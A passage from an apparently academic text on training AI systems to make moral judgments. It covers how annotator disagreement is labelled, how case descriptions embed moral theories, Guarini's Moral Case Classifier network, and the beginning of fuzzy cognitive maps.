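The last condition is very close to what the bottom-up approach requires of its labels. Rawls included it because a judgment deduced from a principle cannot be a fair test of that principle.

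Crowdworkers satisfy some of these conditions quite well, since they have no stake in the case and usually answer from intuition. But most of their cases are hypothetical, which Rawls excluded, and they have nobody to question about the facts. The Reddit cases are real, but readers hear only the author's side. Readers can reply that they need more information, but only about 2% of the judgments in Scruples are replies of this kind.

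Quality control can also bring back the circularity that Rawls avoided. To choose workers for their pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues used a statistical method that estimates reliability from how much workers agree with one another. This is a good way to catch workers who click at random, but a careful worker with unusual moral views may also look unreliable, because they too will disagree with the others. Forbes and colleagues instead gave workers a quiz on the instructions and reviewed sample rules by hand, which is slower but depends less on the workers' moral opinions.

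Cases from a profession may need to be judged by people outside it as well. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) collected the public's views on which patients should have priority for a kidney. They accept that a real system would need medical experts, but doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A hospital could have doctors establish the facts and a wider group decide how much those facts should matter.

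Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that the sixth condition discards every judgment on which competent people differ, so the procedure may justify little beyond what people already accept. The filter in ETHICS is open to the same objection, because a system that scores well on the dataset has learned to match judgments that nearly everyone shares.

Rawls's partial answer is to use the agreed cases to find principles. One test of a principle is then whether it can settle disputed cases in a way that nearly all competent judges accept after discussion. A builder can copy this by training a system on clear cases and testing it on disputed ones, but people must discuss the system's answers, because disputed cases have no agreed labels to compare them with. Without such a discussion, a builder can at least check whether the system recognises a dispute. Hendrycks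 and colleagues set aside about 1,000 posts on which Reddit users had split roughly evenly. Given one of these and one clear post, the best of three fine-tuned language models was less confident about the disputed post 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2020, but a newer one trained only on clear cases, as they were, would also have to learn what is disputed from another source.

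### When annotators disagree

Suppose a mother secretly reads her teenage son's messages because she fears he is in danger. Ten annotators judge the case, and seven say "wrong" while three say "not wrong". The builder can turn these answers into training data in at least three ways.

The simplest way to label a case on which people disagree is to use the majority's verdict. If seven out of ten people judge an act wrong, the label is "wrong", just as it would be if all ten had agreed, and training pushes the system's output towards certainty. The system can't learn from the label that three people disagreed. This is still common practice, as in JETHICS.

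Another option is to use 0.7 as the label. If the system gives probability $q$ to "wrong", its loss on this case is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$, where it equals about 0.61. An output of 0.99 would cost about 1.39. The system therefore learns how people divide on the case, and its loss stays above zero even when it has learned this perfectly.

A label of 0.7 means that seven of ten critics called the mother's action wrong, not that it is 70% as wrong as an action can be. All seven may think it a minor fault. An output of 0.7 is ambiguous. It may be a confident prediction that people will divide seven to three, or a 70% chance that everyone will say "wrong". To separate these possibilities, Lourie and colleagues had their networks output a positive number for each verdict instead of a single probability. Outputs of 7 and 3 give "wrong" a share of 0.7,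 and so do outputs of 700 and 300, but the larger numbers express more confidence in that share. With 7 and 3, the true share has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.40 and 0.93. With 700 and 300, the range is about 0.67 to 0.73.

Keeping the disagreement helped a little. On the Scruples anecdotes, a language model trained on majority labels had an average loss of 1.043. Training on the shares and using the method with two or more positive numbers each reduced it to 1.027. The researchers estimated that a perfect predictor of the shares would have a loss of 0.735, so either method closed only about a twentieth of the gap. Most of the remaining error came from failing to predict how people would react to a long story.

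The builder can also keep each annotator's label separate and tell the system who gave it. Suppose the same ten people judge a man who lies to his dying mother about his brother's arrest, and they again split seven to three, but with a different three dissenting. Both cases have the same majority label and the same share, so only the separate labels show that different people excuse the lie and the spying. From these labels, a system can learn that annotator 4 tends to forgive deception that spares someone's feelings, and use that to predict annotator 4's next verdict.

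Modelling how an individual judges requires many judgments from that person, but crowdsourced collections often have few labels for each case. Half the anecdotes in Scruples, for example, have eight judgments or fewer. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) avoids this problem by concentrating on the 30 Reddit users who had commented most on the posts in Social Chemistry. It uses their comments and five rules of thumb for each situation to model how each user judges. Many situations had only a few rules, mostly supporting one side, so the researchers first had to write more rules with the opposite judgment.

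None of this helps a system that must give everybody the same answer. Suppose that it says "wrong" about the mother with probability $r$, and compare its answer with that of one of the ten annotators, picked at random. The two match with probability

$$0.7r + 0.3(1-r) = 0.3 + 0.4r$$

If 70% of annotators label a case "wrong", a system can match a randomly chosen annotator at most 70% of the time, which it does by always answering "wrong". If it instead answers "wrong" at random 70% of the time, it matches only 58% of the time. No better method can raise the 70% limit, because the system has no information about which annotator it will be compared with. A system that is given the annotator's identity can do better, which is the advantage of keeping each annotator's labels separate.

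For a whole test set, the limit is the average over its cases. If half the cases are unanimous and half split seven to three, the limit is 85%. Lourie and colleagues estimate such limits from the votes. They put the limit for the Scruples anecdotes at 0.71, using a score on which 1 is perfect and every type of verdict counts equally. Individual people scored 0.49. People fall short of the limit partly because they give their own verdict, which is sometimes the minority's, instead of guessing the most common one. A system can therefore beat the average person on this test without having better moral judgment.

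The limit also applies only to agreement with the annotators. If the three who defended the mother are right, the correct answer will match a randomly chosen annotator's answer 30% of the time.

### What a label claims

The builder has to be clear about whether a label records what people think is right or what is right. Forbes and colleagues, Emelin and colleagues and Lourie and colleagues all call their labels descriptive. Hendrycks and colleagues call their commonsense labels normative, meaning knowledge of what *should be*, yet these labels also came from crowdworkers and Reddit users. The datasets differ much more in what their builders claim for them than in the kind of evidence behind them.

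Anyone can check the claim "seven of these ten annotators called it wrong" against the records, and asking more people could show whether the judgement is more widely shared. Whether facts about opinion could ever establish the separate claim "it is wrong" is the old question of deriving an "ought" from an "is". A descriptive label is easier to defend, but it is only as general as the group that produced it. Of the 137 people who worked on Social Chemistry, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, warns that choices of this kind can marginalise some values, because certain cultures now dominate AI development.

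Social Chemistry uses an unusual kind of descriptive label. Workers had to record the judgment that a rule expresses, even if they disagreed with it, and then estimate what share of people would agree. These estimates mark "it's okay to have an abortion" as controversial without a poll, but they don't measure actual agreement, and they vary with the person making them. When 50 workers rated the same 400 rules, women and city dwellers tended to expect somewhat more agreement than other workers.

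Hendrycks and colleagues had Indian workers relabel the short commonsense scenarios in their test set, and the majority verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and other misunderstandings rather than cultural differences. The figure doesn't measure how often Indians and Americans agree on moral questions in general, because the scenarios had already been filtered for agreement among English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the workers who wrote them had avoided the topics on which cultures are most likely to differ.

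Some labels are not about morality. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise Delphi, which was trained on all four of these collections and one other, for answering "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. That is unwise but hardly immoral. The workers on Social Chemistry marked whether each rule was about morality, social convention, practical advice or just how things are, but Forbes and colleagues trained their own models on all of them. A builder who wants only moral judgments can use these marks to remove much of the non-moral material.

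Talat and colleagues make the more serious criticism that a system that outputs moral verdicts is normative, even if its builders say the labels were descriptive. The output "It's wrong" is still a claim about how things ought to be. They also see a conflict between describing moral views and giving moral guidance, because a survey of moral views should include diverse opinions, but a guide that adopts all of them contradicts itself.

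They are right about a system that simply answers "it's wrong". But a builder can have the system output a prediction instead, such as "About 70% of American crowdworkers in 2020 would have called this wrong", which may be true or false. It is harder when the system has to act, for instance by deleting a message. Since the system must either delete the message or keep it, someone has to decide whether 70% is enough, and that is a normative decision that the descriptive labels don't contain.

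Talat and colleagues also explain why averaging more opinions won't turn the prediction into a moral truth. At a livestock contest, the mean of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the real weight because high guesses offset low ones, and a scale could confirm the result. Prejudices don't cancel out when most people share them. In parts of Europe, the majority holds hostile views of Roma people, and a thousand more labels from the same population would only reproduce those views more accurately.

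### How to describe a case

The system receives only a description of each case. Traditionally, the builder picks a list of features and codes each case by hand. According to Charisi and colleagues, the builder already partly chooses a moral theory at this step.

Some notation makes their point exact. Write $\phi(x)$ for the description of case $x$. If two cases have the same description, then

$$\phi(x_1) = \phi(x_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_\theta(\phi(x_1)) = f_\theta(\phi(x_2))$$

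whatever values training gives to $\theta$. Imagine that one nurse gives a patient too much of a drug by mistake and another does so in order to kill, and that both patients recover. If the features are the harm done, the benefit and the patient's consent, the two cases look identical, and no amount of training will separate them. In effect the builder has decided that the nurse's intention makes no difference.

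Including a feature does not rule out any theory. If the description records the nurse's intention, training can still give it no weight, depending on the labels. The choice of features therefore excludes theories that need an omitted feature, without selecting one of the rest. This suggests recording as much as possible, but each added feature also increases the number of patterns that fit the same few dozen labelled cases, so the builder has to leave something out.

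A builder can find some of the mistakes by looking for identical descriptions with different labels. If the training set contains both nurses, one labelled "permissible" and the other "wrong", the system receives one description with two labels and can at best compromise between them. Such a clash suggests that the description is missing a feature. Disagreement between annotators can also cause it, so the builder should have one person judge both cases in full. If that person also gives them different labels, the description is probably at fault.

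Convenience also influences what goes into the list, since it is easier to count injuries than to code a motive. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes that consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, has thrived in machine learning, and that researchers praise it as mathematically robust and efficient to implement.

Freedman and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the features themselves. They asked 100 people to name four attributes that ought to affect a patient's priority for a kidney and four that ought not. Age came up 80 times as something that ought to count and 10 times as something that ought not. For health-related behaviour, such as drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for general health 44 and 9. Having dependents came next, with 18 and 5, but the researchers kept only the first three. They then had 289 other people choose between patients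 described by those three attributes.

The researchers still made important decisions. They had mentioned age as an example in the question, and they acknowledge that this probably increased its count. They also reduced each attribute to two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. That leaves eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank won 94% of the comparisons that included that profile. None of the profiles included children, so participants could not favour a patient who had them. Consulting the public made the list of attributes easier to justify, but a system trained on these choices still could not consider children, just as if an engineer had left them out.

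A list of features also loses the structure of events. "Killing: yes; self-defence: yes" doesn't show who attacked whom. Guarini's network takes each case as input in a sequence of phrases, which can show who does what to whom, and with what motive or result. This keeps Jack's role distinct from Jill's. But the phrases come from a fixed stock, and if none of them mentions a promise, no promise can affect the verdict.

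Free text removes that restriction, since the description can include anything people can put into words. The argument of Charisi and colleagues still applies, though, because the writer decides what to mention, even if the builder no longer draws up a list. In the anecdote about the salesperson, the author explains that he was happy with his insurance and wanted to save both of them time. If the salesperson had written it, readers might have learned how many people had closed their doors on him that day.

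The writer's choice of words can give away the verdict as well. Emelin and colleagues told their workers to describe actions without words such as "steal" and "assaulted", so that a system could not recognise wrongdoing by vocabulary alone. They then tested how well a language model could tell the moral actions from the immoral ones. Given only the action, it was right 79% to 84% of the time, depending on how they divided the stories between training and test. Adding the norm, the situation and the intention raised accuracy to between 90% and 93%, which suggests that context helps. Adding the consequence raised it to 99%. But the workers had usually given good actions good consequences and bad actions bad ones, so the model only had to recognise whether the ending was happy. It could learn from this pattern to judge actions by their results without being told to, and these stories would rarely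 teach it that a lie can be wrong even when it turns out well.

Intentions have the opposite problem in these stories. Every story states one, but the labels provide no evidence that it matters. The moral and the immoral action share an intention, which is always a reasonable goal, such as tiring out an energetic dog. A system can learn from this that some ways of pursuing a goal are wrong, but it never sees a bad purpose make an otherwise acceptable action wrong.

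Charisi and colleagues' argument therefore applies to free text too, but there it concerns the contrasts between cases instead of a list of features. A system can learn whether something matters only if the training set contains cases that differ in that respect and not in others. Builders already collect similar pairs for other reasons. In ETHICS, for example, one person holds a lift door for a running man and another presses the button to close it. A builder can let the annotators decide whether intentions matter by having them label a pair of cases about the two nurses, in which one gives an overdose by mistake and the other gives the same overdose in an attempt to kill.

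## Training a small neural network on moral cases

In a plain weighted sum, a feature pushes the verdict in the same direction in every case. Some sets of labels are impossible to learn on those terms, and four cases about promises are enough to prove it. Let $A$ be 1 if someone keeps a promise and 0 if they break it. Let $B$ be 1 if the promised act is a crime and 0 if it is lawful. Suppose that people call the action permissible when exactly one of the two holds:

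| Case | $A$ | $B$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise to do something lawful | 0 | 0 | Impermissible |
| Keeps a promise to do something lawful | 1 | 0 | Permissible |
| Breaks a promise to commit a crime | 0 | 1 | Permissible |
| Keeps a promise to commit a crime | 1 | 1 | Impermissible |

A weighted sum gives each case the score $s = b + w_AA + w_BB$, where the constant $b$ is the *bias*. Say that a positive score means "permissible" and a negative one "impermissible". To get all four labels right, the weights must satisfy

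$$-b > 0, \qquad b + w_A > 0, \qquad b + w_B > 0, \qquad -b - w_A - w_B > 0$$

Adding the four left-hand sides cancels everything, which leaves $0 > 0$. So no weights fit these labels, however long the training lasts.

A product term, like the one for illegal protests, solves the problem. With a bias of −0.5, weights of 1 for $A$ and for $B$, and a weight of −2 for their product, the score is

$$s = -0.5 + A + B - 2AB$$

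and the four cases score −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, as they should. Keeping the promise instead of breaking it changes the score by $1 - 2B$. That is a gain of 1 if the promised act is lawful and a loss of 1 if it is a crime, so one feature has reversed the force of the other.

Here a person had to think of the product, but a neural network can find an equivalent during training, because it has *hidden units* between its input and its output. For example, one hidden unit could switch on when $A + B$ exceeds 0.5, and another when $A + B$ exceeds 1.5. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their values, 1 for on and 0 for off, then $h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$ has the right sign in all four cases. Real networks use units that switch on gradually, so that training can improve the network in small steps.

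The product $AB$ also has an everyday name, "commits a crime", since it is 1 exactly when the person commits the crime. A builder who lists this as a third feature can go back to a plain sum, in which keeping a promise always counts in favour and committing a crime always counts against. Whether a feature always counts in the same direction therefore depends partly on which other features are listed. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* discusses another description, on which nobody has to keep a promise that should not have been made. Much of the judgement would then depend on a feature such as "breaks a binding promise", but someone has to decide which promises bind. For instance, a father may promise his daughter a trip to a parade, but a stranger may not do so without asking her parents.

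### The Moral Case Classifier

The Moral Case Classifier, which Guarini trained on cases about Jack and Jill, has 24 hidden units and did not train reliably with fewer. According to *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), its purpose was to understand how people reason about ethics, not to equip robots to deal with people. It has still influenced builders. *Artificial Moral Cognition*, a proposal for a machine that learns moral patterns from data, names Guarini among those who had suggested the idea and adds that builders had rarely put it into practice.

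Every case consists of an agent, an action and the person affected, followed by any motives and consequences. There are two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences, which makes 18 phrases. Each phrase has its own code of eight numbers, one for each input unit. *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) labels cases such as "Jill kills Jack to make money" and "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge" as −1, for impermissible. The label is 1 if Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved.

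The network receives a case one phrase at a time, so it needs a memory. After each phrase, 24 *context units* store a copy of the hidden units' values and feed it back when the next phrase arrives. In the standard notation for networks of this type,

$$h_t = g(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1} + c), \qquad y_t = g(v \cdot h_t + d)$$

where $x_t$ is the code of the phrase at step $t$, $h_t$ is the list of 24 hidden values, $h_{t-1}$ is the copy from the step before, and $y_t$ is the value of the single output unit. The function $g$ squeezes each sum into a fixed range. Training adjusts $W$, $U$, $v$, $c$ and $d$, though an algorithm modelled on evolution could also search for them, as *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes. After the last phrase, the hidden values summarise the whole case, and the output unit turns that summary into a verdict.

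The network has only 57 units. If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, as is usual, these have $8 \times 24 + 24 \times 24 + 24 = 792$ connections, or more than 13 for each of the 59 training cases. The results on the 267 test cases therefore matter far more than those on the training cases. In four training cases, someone killed to escape an imposed burden, and in four others, someone allowed another person to die for the same purpose. The test set contained 33 more of each kind. The network classified all 33 killings as impermissible and all 33 cases of allowing to die as permissible.

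That is a good result from eight examples, but the test cases used the same 18 phrases as the training cases. These phrases allow $2 \times 2 \times 2^{14} = 65{,}536$ combinations if Jack and Jill can swap roles and any set of motives and consequences may occur. Guarini's 326 cases cover about half a percent of these combinations, many of which make no sense.

### Grading unfinished cases

Guarini compared two ways of training. In *straight training*, the target for the output is 0 until the case is complete. In *subcase training*, the network has to classify the case while it is still coming in. For "Jill kills Jack in self-defence", straight training would set the targets 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the four phrases. Subcase training could set the target to −1 after "Jill kills Jack" and then to 1 after "in self-defence".

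Subcase training worked far better than straight training. It trained some networks that straight training could not train at all, and it was always faster where both methods worked. This is probably because it gives feedback when it is useful. Under straight training, the network gets its first signal that killing matters several phrases later, after the trace of "kills" has passed through the context units many times. Until then, the target of 0 penalises the network for leaning towards any verdict. Subcase training also extracts several labelled examples from each case, many of them short. In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) had made a similar point about learning in general, noting that networks often have to learn the simplest skills before more sophisticated ones.

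Subcase training requires somebody to label the unfinished cases too. Labelling "Jill kills Jack" impermissible when nothing else is known amounts to a presumption against killing, and changing the label when "in self-defence" is added amounts to marking that phrase as a reason in favour. The labels of finished cases contain this information only indirectly. A builder who uses subcase training has therefore come a little closer to stating principles, which affects what one may conclude from finding something like principles in the trained network.

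A network that takes in a case phrase by phrase can also reach a different verdict when the order of the phrases changes. People have the same weakness. Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, compared a network that was subject to such effects with one that was not, and found that the network with order effects had advantages in learning and coped better with noise. Order effects still seem to be a defect in a moral judge, so a builder who wants these advantages can present each case in several orders and check that the verdict stays the same.

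### Cases as points in a space

On Churchland's view, moral knowledge consists of skills, above all the skill of recognising what kind of situation one is in, and a network stores skills in its connections, which is a reason to look inside one. The values of 24 hidden units at one moment define a point in a 24-dimensional space. Before training, the points for different cases can lie anywhere. Training gradually moves them until similar cases lie close together around a typical example, or *prototype*.

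Churchland's model is a network that learned to recognise faces. Its space of hidden values divided into a region for faces and a region for everything else. The face region split into male and female regions, each containing spots for particular people. Churchland conjectures that human brains divide actions in the same way, first separating morally significant actions from others, then dividing the significant ones into bad and praiseworthy, and the bad ones into lying, cheating, stealing and so on. A situation is morally ambiguous if it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible actions. One example is hearing a trivial but hurtful slur about a friend, when telling the friend would be honest but keeping quiet would be kind.

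On Churchland's account, each side in a moral dispute stresses some aspects of the situation to push the other person's representation of it towards a different prototype. In a dispute about abortion, one side describes a "mindless clutch of cells" and the other a miniature person. Churchland doubts that people usually settle moral disputes by deducing conclusions from shared premises.

Churchland's later paper *Rules* argues that moral skill cannot consist in following rules. Nobody can write down rules that would turn a reader into a pianist or a chess master, and no living creature could pick out the relevant rules from a huge stock and apply them in time. The argument about speed has less force for machines than for brains. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* points out that computers already run an operating system with more than 200 million lines of code.

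Churchland had only sketched a moral space. Guarini examined a small one in a trained network by recording its 24 hidden values at the end of each of the 326 cases. To make 24 dimensions manageable, Guarini used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the cases differ most, then repeats this at right angles to the directions already found, until there are as many directions as dimensions. Guarini drew each case as a cone whose position, width, height, tilt and colours showed its values along the first 14 of these directions.

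Every permissible case lay on one side of zero along the first component, and every impermissible case lay on the other. This is not very surprising, because the output unit computes one weighted sum of the hidden values. Training therefore has to push the two classes apart in some direction, and the gap between them is easily the biggest difference among the points. The order within each class is more informative. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case further towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way.

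Other components picked out finer groups. Among the permissible cases, those that involved escaping a burden or saving many innocent lives scored high on the fifth component, and those that involved both scored higher still. The network was trained only on verdicts, with no information about which cases resemble each other, so it learned these similarities as a by-product.

### The case that lay on the wrong side

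Guarini was interested in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about someone who wakes up in a hospital, connected by force to a violinist who will die without the use of this person's kidneys for nine months. If it is permissible to disconnect oneself, Thomson argued, it is also permissible to end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, because there too force has made one life dependent on another. Some people reply that disconnecting only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion kills. Guarini followed this reply in labelling the cases, so escaping a burden is permissible by allowing someone to die but impermissible by killing. Yet some people who start with these verdicts change their minds when they hear Thomson's argument. Guarini wanted to know how two cases with opposite verdicts could seem alike to the same person.

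To measure likeness, Guarini used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which counts how far a point lies from the middle of a cluster relative to how widely the cluster spreads. Imagine all cases on a line. The permissible ones centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible ones centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A new case at 6 is 6 units from the permissible centre and only 4 from the impermissible one. But it is $6/4 = 1.5$ standard deviations from the permissible cases and $4/1 = 4$ from the impermissible ones, so by this measure it is more like the permissible cases. In several dimensions the formula is

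$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the cluster's centre and the matrix $\Sigma$ records how much its points vary in each direction and how those variations go together.

In the revealing case, which Guarini quotes in full, Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result is freed from nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as it had learned to do with such killings, but by Mahalanobis distance the case was closer to the permissible cluster. The phrases about the burden, the bed and the privacy had appeared in many permissible training cases, and Guarini concludes that they still influenced the network even though the killing determined its verdict.

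### Does the network follow standards?

Guarini infers that the network has *implicit contributory standards*, because its connections make killing count against an action and freedom from a burden count in favour. To explain the revealing case, Guarini adds that the balance shifts between layers. In the hidden units, the freedom outweighs the killing. In the connections to the output unit, the killing still counts against the action and the freedom still counts in favour, but the amounts change so that the killing outweighs the freedom.

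Two tests support the claim about directions. In the first, the network received only "Jack kills Jill" and classified it as "impermissible". In the second, Guarini replaced the verb with a code the network had never received. The network classified the case as "permissible" when the input was that Jill did this unknown thing to Jack and that freedom from an imposed burden resulted.

Both tests are harder to interpret than they seem. No complete training case consisted only of "Jack kills Jill", but during subcase training the network was presumably graded on those words as the beginning of longer cases. The network processes the blank's unfamiliar code like any other set of numbers, and that code may have been closer to the code for "allows to die" than to the code for "kills". Testing a few hundred random codes for the blank would show whether the answer depends on the code chosen.

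Guarini's best argument is against the view that killing to escape a burden counts against an action only as an indivisible whole, with its parts contributing nothing. That view would not explain why adding "kills" reliably moves a case one way and adding "freedom from an imposed burden" moves it the other. A learner that treated every case as an indivisible whole would also have no basis for judging new ones. The numbers of cases don't explain the pattern either, since equally many cases of escaping a burden were permissible and impermissible. The argument seems right, and it rules out the most extreme form of holism as a description of this network.

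The claim that the amounts change is much weaker. Every verdict of the network mentioned so far can be reproduced by adding up fixed weights: −3 for killing, 2 for freedom from an imposed burden, −2 each for revenge and profit, 4 for self-defence, 2 for the relief of extreme suffering, and 0 for everything else. This includes the verdict on the revealing case, which scores −1. So these verdicts alone are no reason to think that any feature's weight varies, and the only evidence that it does comes from the distances.

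The distances have a simpler explanation. In the example of cases on a line, suppose that the network answers "impermissible" for everything above 5. It then calls the case at 6 impermissible even though that case lies nearer to the permissible cluster, like Guarini's, and no feature has changed its weight between layers. This happens only because the permissible cases are more spread out. Measuring the spread of the two clusters would show whether this happened in the real network. But the spread is hard to estimate, because each cluster's matrix contains 300 separate numbers and the two clusters have only 326 cases between them.

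Guarini anticipates the objection that the measure is arbitrary. He replies that the Mahalanobis distance suits many kinds of distribution and that principal components are a standard tool for studying networks. He also argues that nothing important depends on the choice, because a different measure might change which cases count as similar, but any account of similarity needs features that contribute in some direction. This second argument supports the claim about directions but not the revealing case, which is interesting only if it really is more like the permissible cases, and by another measure it might not be.

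Retraining the network from different random weights would be a further check, because its hidden space will be arranged differently. If the revealing case changed clusters between runs, its position would be due to chance in training.

Because the network is small, a computer can also test the claim about directions directly, by entering every combination of roles, motives and consequences once with "kills" and once with "allows to die" and comparing the outputs. There are 32,768 such pairs, which take seconds to run. If "kills" never gets the higher score, then killing counts against an action, relative to allowing someone to die, in all of these cases. A single coherent case in which "kills" gets the higher score would show that the network can reverse the feature's effect.

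Even a perfect result would be little evidence for or against Dancy's particularism, because revenge, profit and self-defence each nearly always count the same way morally. A network that learns from labels in which no feature changes direction will behave as if none does. Testing whether a network can manage without contributory standards would require training it on cases like the four promises. Guarini also cautions that what holds for so simple a network may not hold for more complex ones.

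### Changing a verdict by contrast

A moral judge should also be able to revise a verdict. In 2006, Guarini considered how networks of this kind might do so using *contrast cases*, which are nearly identical cases with different verdicts. In one pair, Jill either kills Jack or allows him to die, in both cases to escape a burden. The killing is judged impermissible and the allowing to die permissible. Anyone who thinks the difference between killing and allowing to die doesn't matter here has to change one of the verdicts.

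Contrasts between cases can also show whether a feature counts for or against an action. Guarini imagines people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. To get out, they must kill him in one version, seriously wound him in another, and ask him to make an effort to move in a third. Even if all three are permissible, the killing resembles the wounding far more than it resembles the request, and it would be almost perverse to defend the killing on the grounds that one may ask a man to move. This makes sense if killing still counts against the action when the lives saved outweigh it. If the emergency cancelled the wrongness of killing altogether, the killing and the request should look alike.

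Guarini concluded in 2006 that particularists have some legitimate insights but may underestimate certain kinds of principles, because revising verdicts seems to depend on them. Contrasting two cases shows that one phrase changed the network's verdict, but not whether it *ought* to. To decide that, people usually appeal to something general, such as the claim that killing is worse than allowing to die. A particularist could answer that one need only judge whether the difference matters in this pair. But the test set contains 33 killings of the same kind, and anyone who changes the verdict on one needs a reason not to change the others.

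The network cannot carry out the method alone. It takes in one case at a time, never compares two, and cannot change its own labels. Guarini suggests that a separate process could read the hidden values, find cases that lie near others with the opposite verdict, and flag them for explicit argument. A program could find the candidates, since 326 cases form only 52,975 pairs, but someone would then have to review them, and people can keep only a few cases in mind at once.

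A contrast also does not settle which verdict should change. Someone moved by the likeness between the violinist and the pregnancy can decide that abortion is permissible in such a case, or that disconnecting the violinist was wrong after all. Guarini's modest standard of coherence requires only that people who admit two cases are alike either treat them alike or name a difference that justifies treating them differently. Two people can both satisfy it while reaching opposite conclusions. Guarini proposes that positions in the hidden space might indicate which verdict to change, so that an impermissible case lying among permissible ones would be the one to revise. This might predict which arguments will persuade a person, but it is doubtful as moral advice because the positions come from the labels under dispute.

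Once somebody has chosen, the network needs retraining, which may also change its verdicts on other cases. Suppose a builder relabels killings that free someone from a burden as permissible. With the fixed weights given earlier, training could raise the weight of freedom from 2 to 4, or it could change the weight of killing from −3 to −1. Either change gives these cases a score of 1. But the second change also raises the score for killing someone to relieve extreme suffering from −1 to 1, so the network would approve mercy killing too. The builder can prevent this by keeping labelled cases of mercy killing in the training set, but only after realising that the two questions are connected.

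Some revisions need a concept that the descriptions lack. Guarini compares a rape with an enslavement. Their descriptions in the Moral Case Classifier's format would share no phrase, so the network would have no basis for grouping them except that both are wrong. A person who learns the word "autonomy" can suddenly see what connects them. For the network to make this connection, someone would have to add a code for violations of autonomy, describe the old cases again, and train the network on the new descriptions. Guarini also considers training it on only a handful of new cases, with a second system that detects violations of autonomy and adds them to each description, but doubts that this would work quickly enough to resemble what happens in people.

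## Fuzzy and evolutionary methods

Guarini's cases have no degrees, since Jill either kills Jack or allows him to die, and the label is 1 or −1. In a hospital, a treatment can cause some pain, the patient may only half understand what the doctors propose, and colleagues may later call the decision slightly wrong. Experts also need a long time to collect even a few dozen such cases. Researchers have tried two other branches of soft computing on them. Fuzzy logic gives words like "slightly" an exact meaning, and evolutionary algorithms find a good system by varying many candidates and keeping the better ones.

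### Degrees of membership

An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A *fuzzy set* $A$ contains things to a degree, which a membership function $\mu_A$ gives as a number from 0 to 1. Take the set of serious pains, with pain measured from 0 to 10. A builder might decide that a pain of 4 or less is not serious at all and that a pain of 8 or more is fully serious, with a straight line in between:

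$$\mu_{\text{serious}}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 4 \\ (x-4)/4 & 4 < x < 8 \\ 1 & x \ge 8 \end{cases}$$

A pain of 6 is then serious to degree 0.5.

A degree of truth is different from a probability. Suppose one patient will certainly have a pain of 6 after an operation, while another has an even chance of a pain of 10 or no pain. "The pain will be serious" is true to degree 0.5 for the first patient and has a probability of 0.5 for the second. After the operation, the second patient's probability becomes 0 or 1, but the first patient's degree stays at 0.5 because the pain was never uncertain. Degrees and probabilities also follow different rules. The probability that a pain is both serious and not serious is 0. Fuzzy logic usually computes "not" as $1-\mu$ and "and" as the smaller of two degrees, so a pain of 6 is both serious and not serious to degree 0.5.

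A label can record such a degree, but the builder has to fix the scale with examples, or two people will label the same case 0.7 and 0.4. An ordinary network can learn these labels too, but fuzzy logic adds a way to reason with degrees in rules that people can read.

The rule "if the pain is serious and consent is lacking, the treatment is wrong" might be applied to a drowsy patient who more or less agreed, so that consent is lacking to degree 0.2. A pain of 6 is serious to degree 0.5, so the rule makes the treatment wrong to degree $\min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2$. Raising the pain to 10 changes nothing, because 0.2 is still the smaller number. Some fuzzy systems multiply the degrees instead, so the same increase in pain raises the wrongness from 0.1 to 0.2. Whether greater pain makes a treatment worse when the patient has partly consented is a moral question, and a builder who picks a formula for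 "and" has answered it, perhaps without noticing. Choosing the points 4 and 8 also involves a moral judgment, because moving them to 2 and 6 would make a pain of 6 fully serious.

### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A *fuzzy cognitive map* is a diagram of named concepts with arrows between them. Each concept is a node with a value, usually between 0 and 1. Each arrow has a weight, positive if the first concept raises the second and negative if it lowers it. At every step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that point to it, multiplied by the weights, and a function squeezes the sum back into range:

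$$a_i(t+1) = g\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,a_j(t)\Big), \qquad g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the value of node $i$ at step $t$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of the arrow from $j$ to $i$, and $g$ is the logistic function. Some versions add the node's own previous value to the sum.

Suppose three nodes point to a node called "intervene":

| Node | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
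| Harm | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.28 |
| Patient refusal | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.90 |

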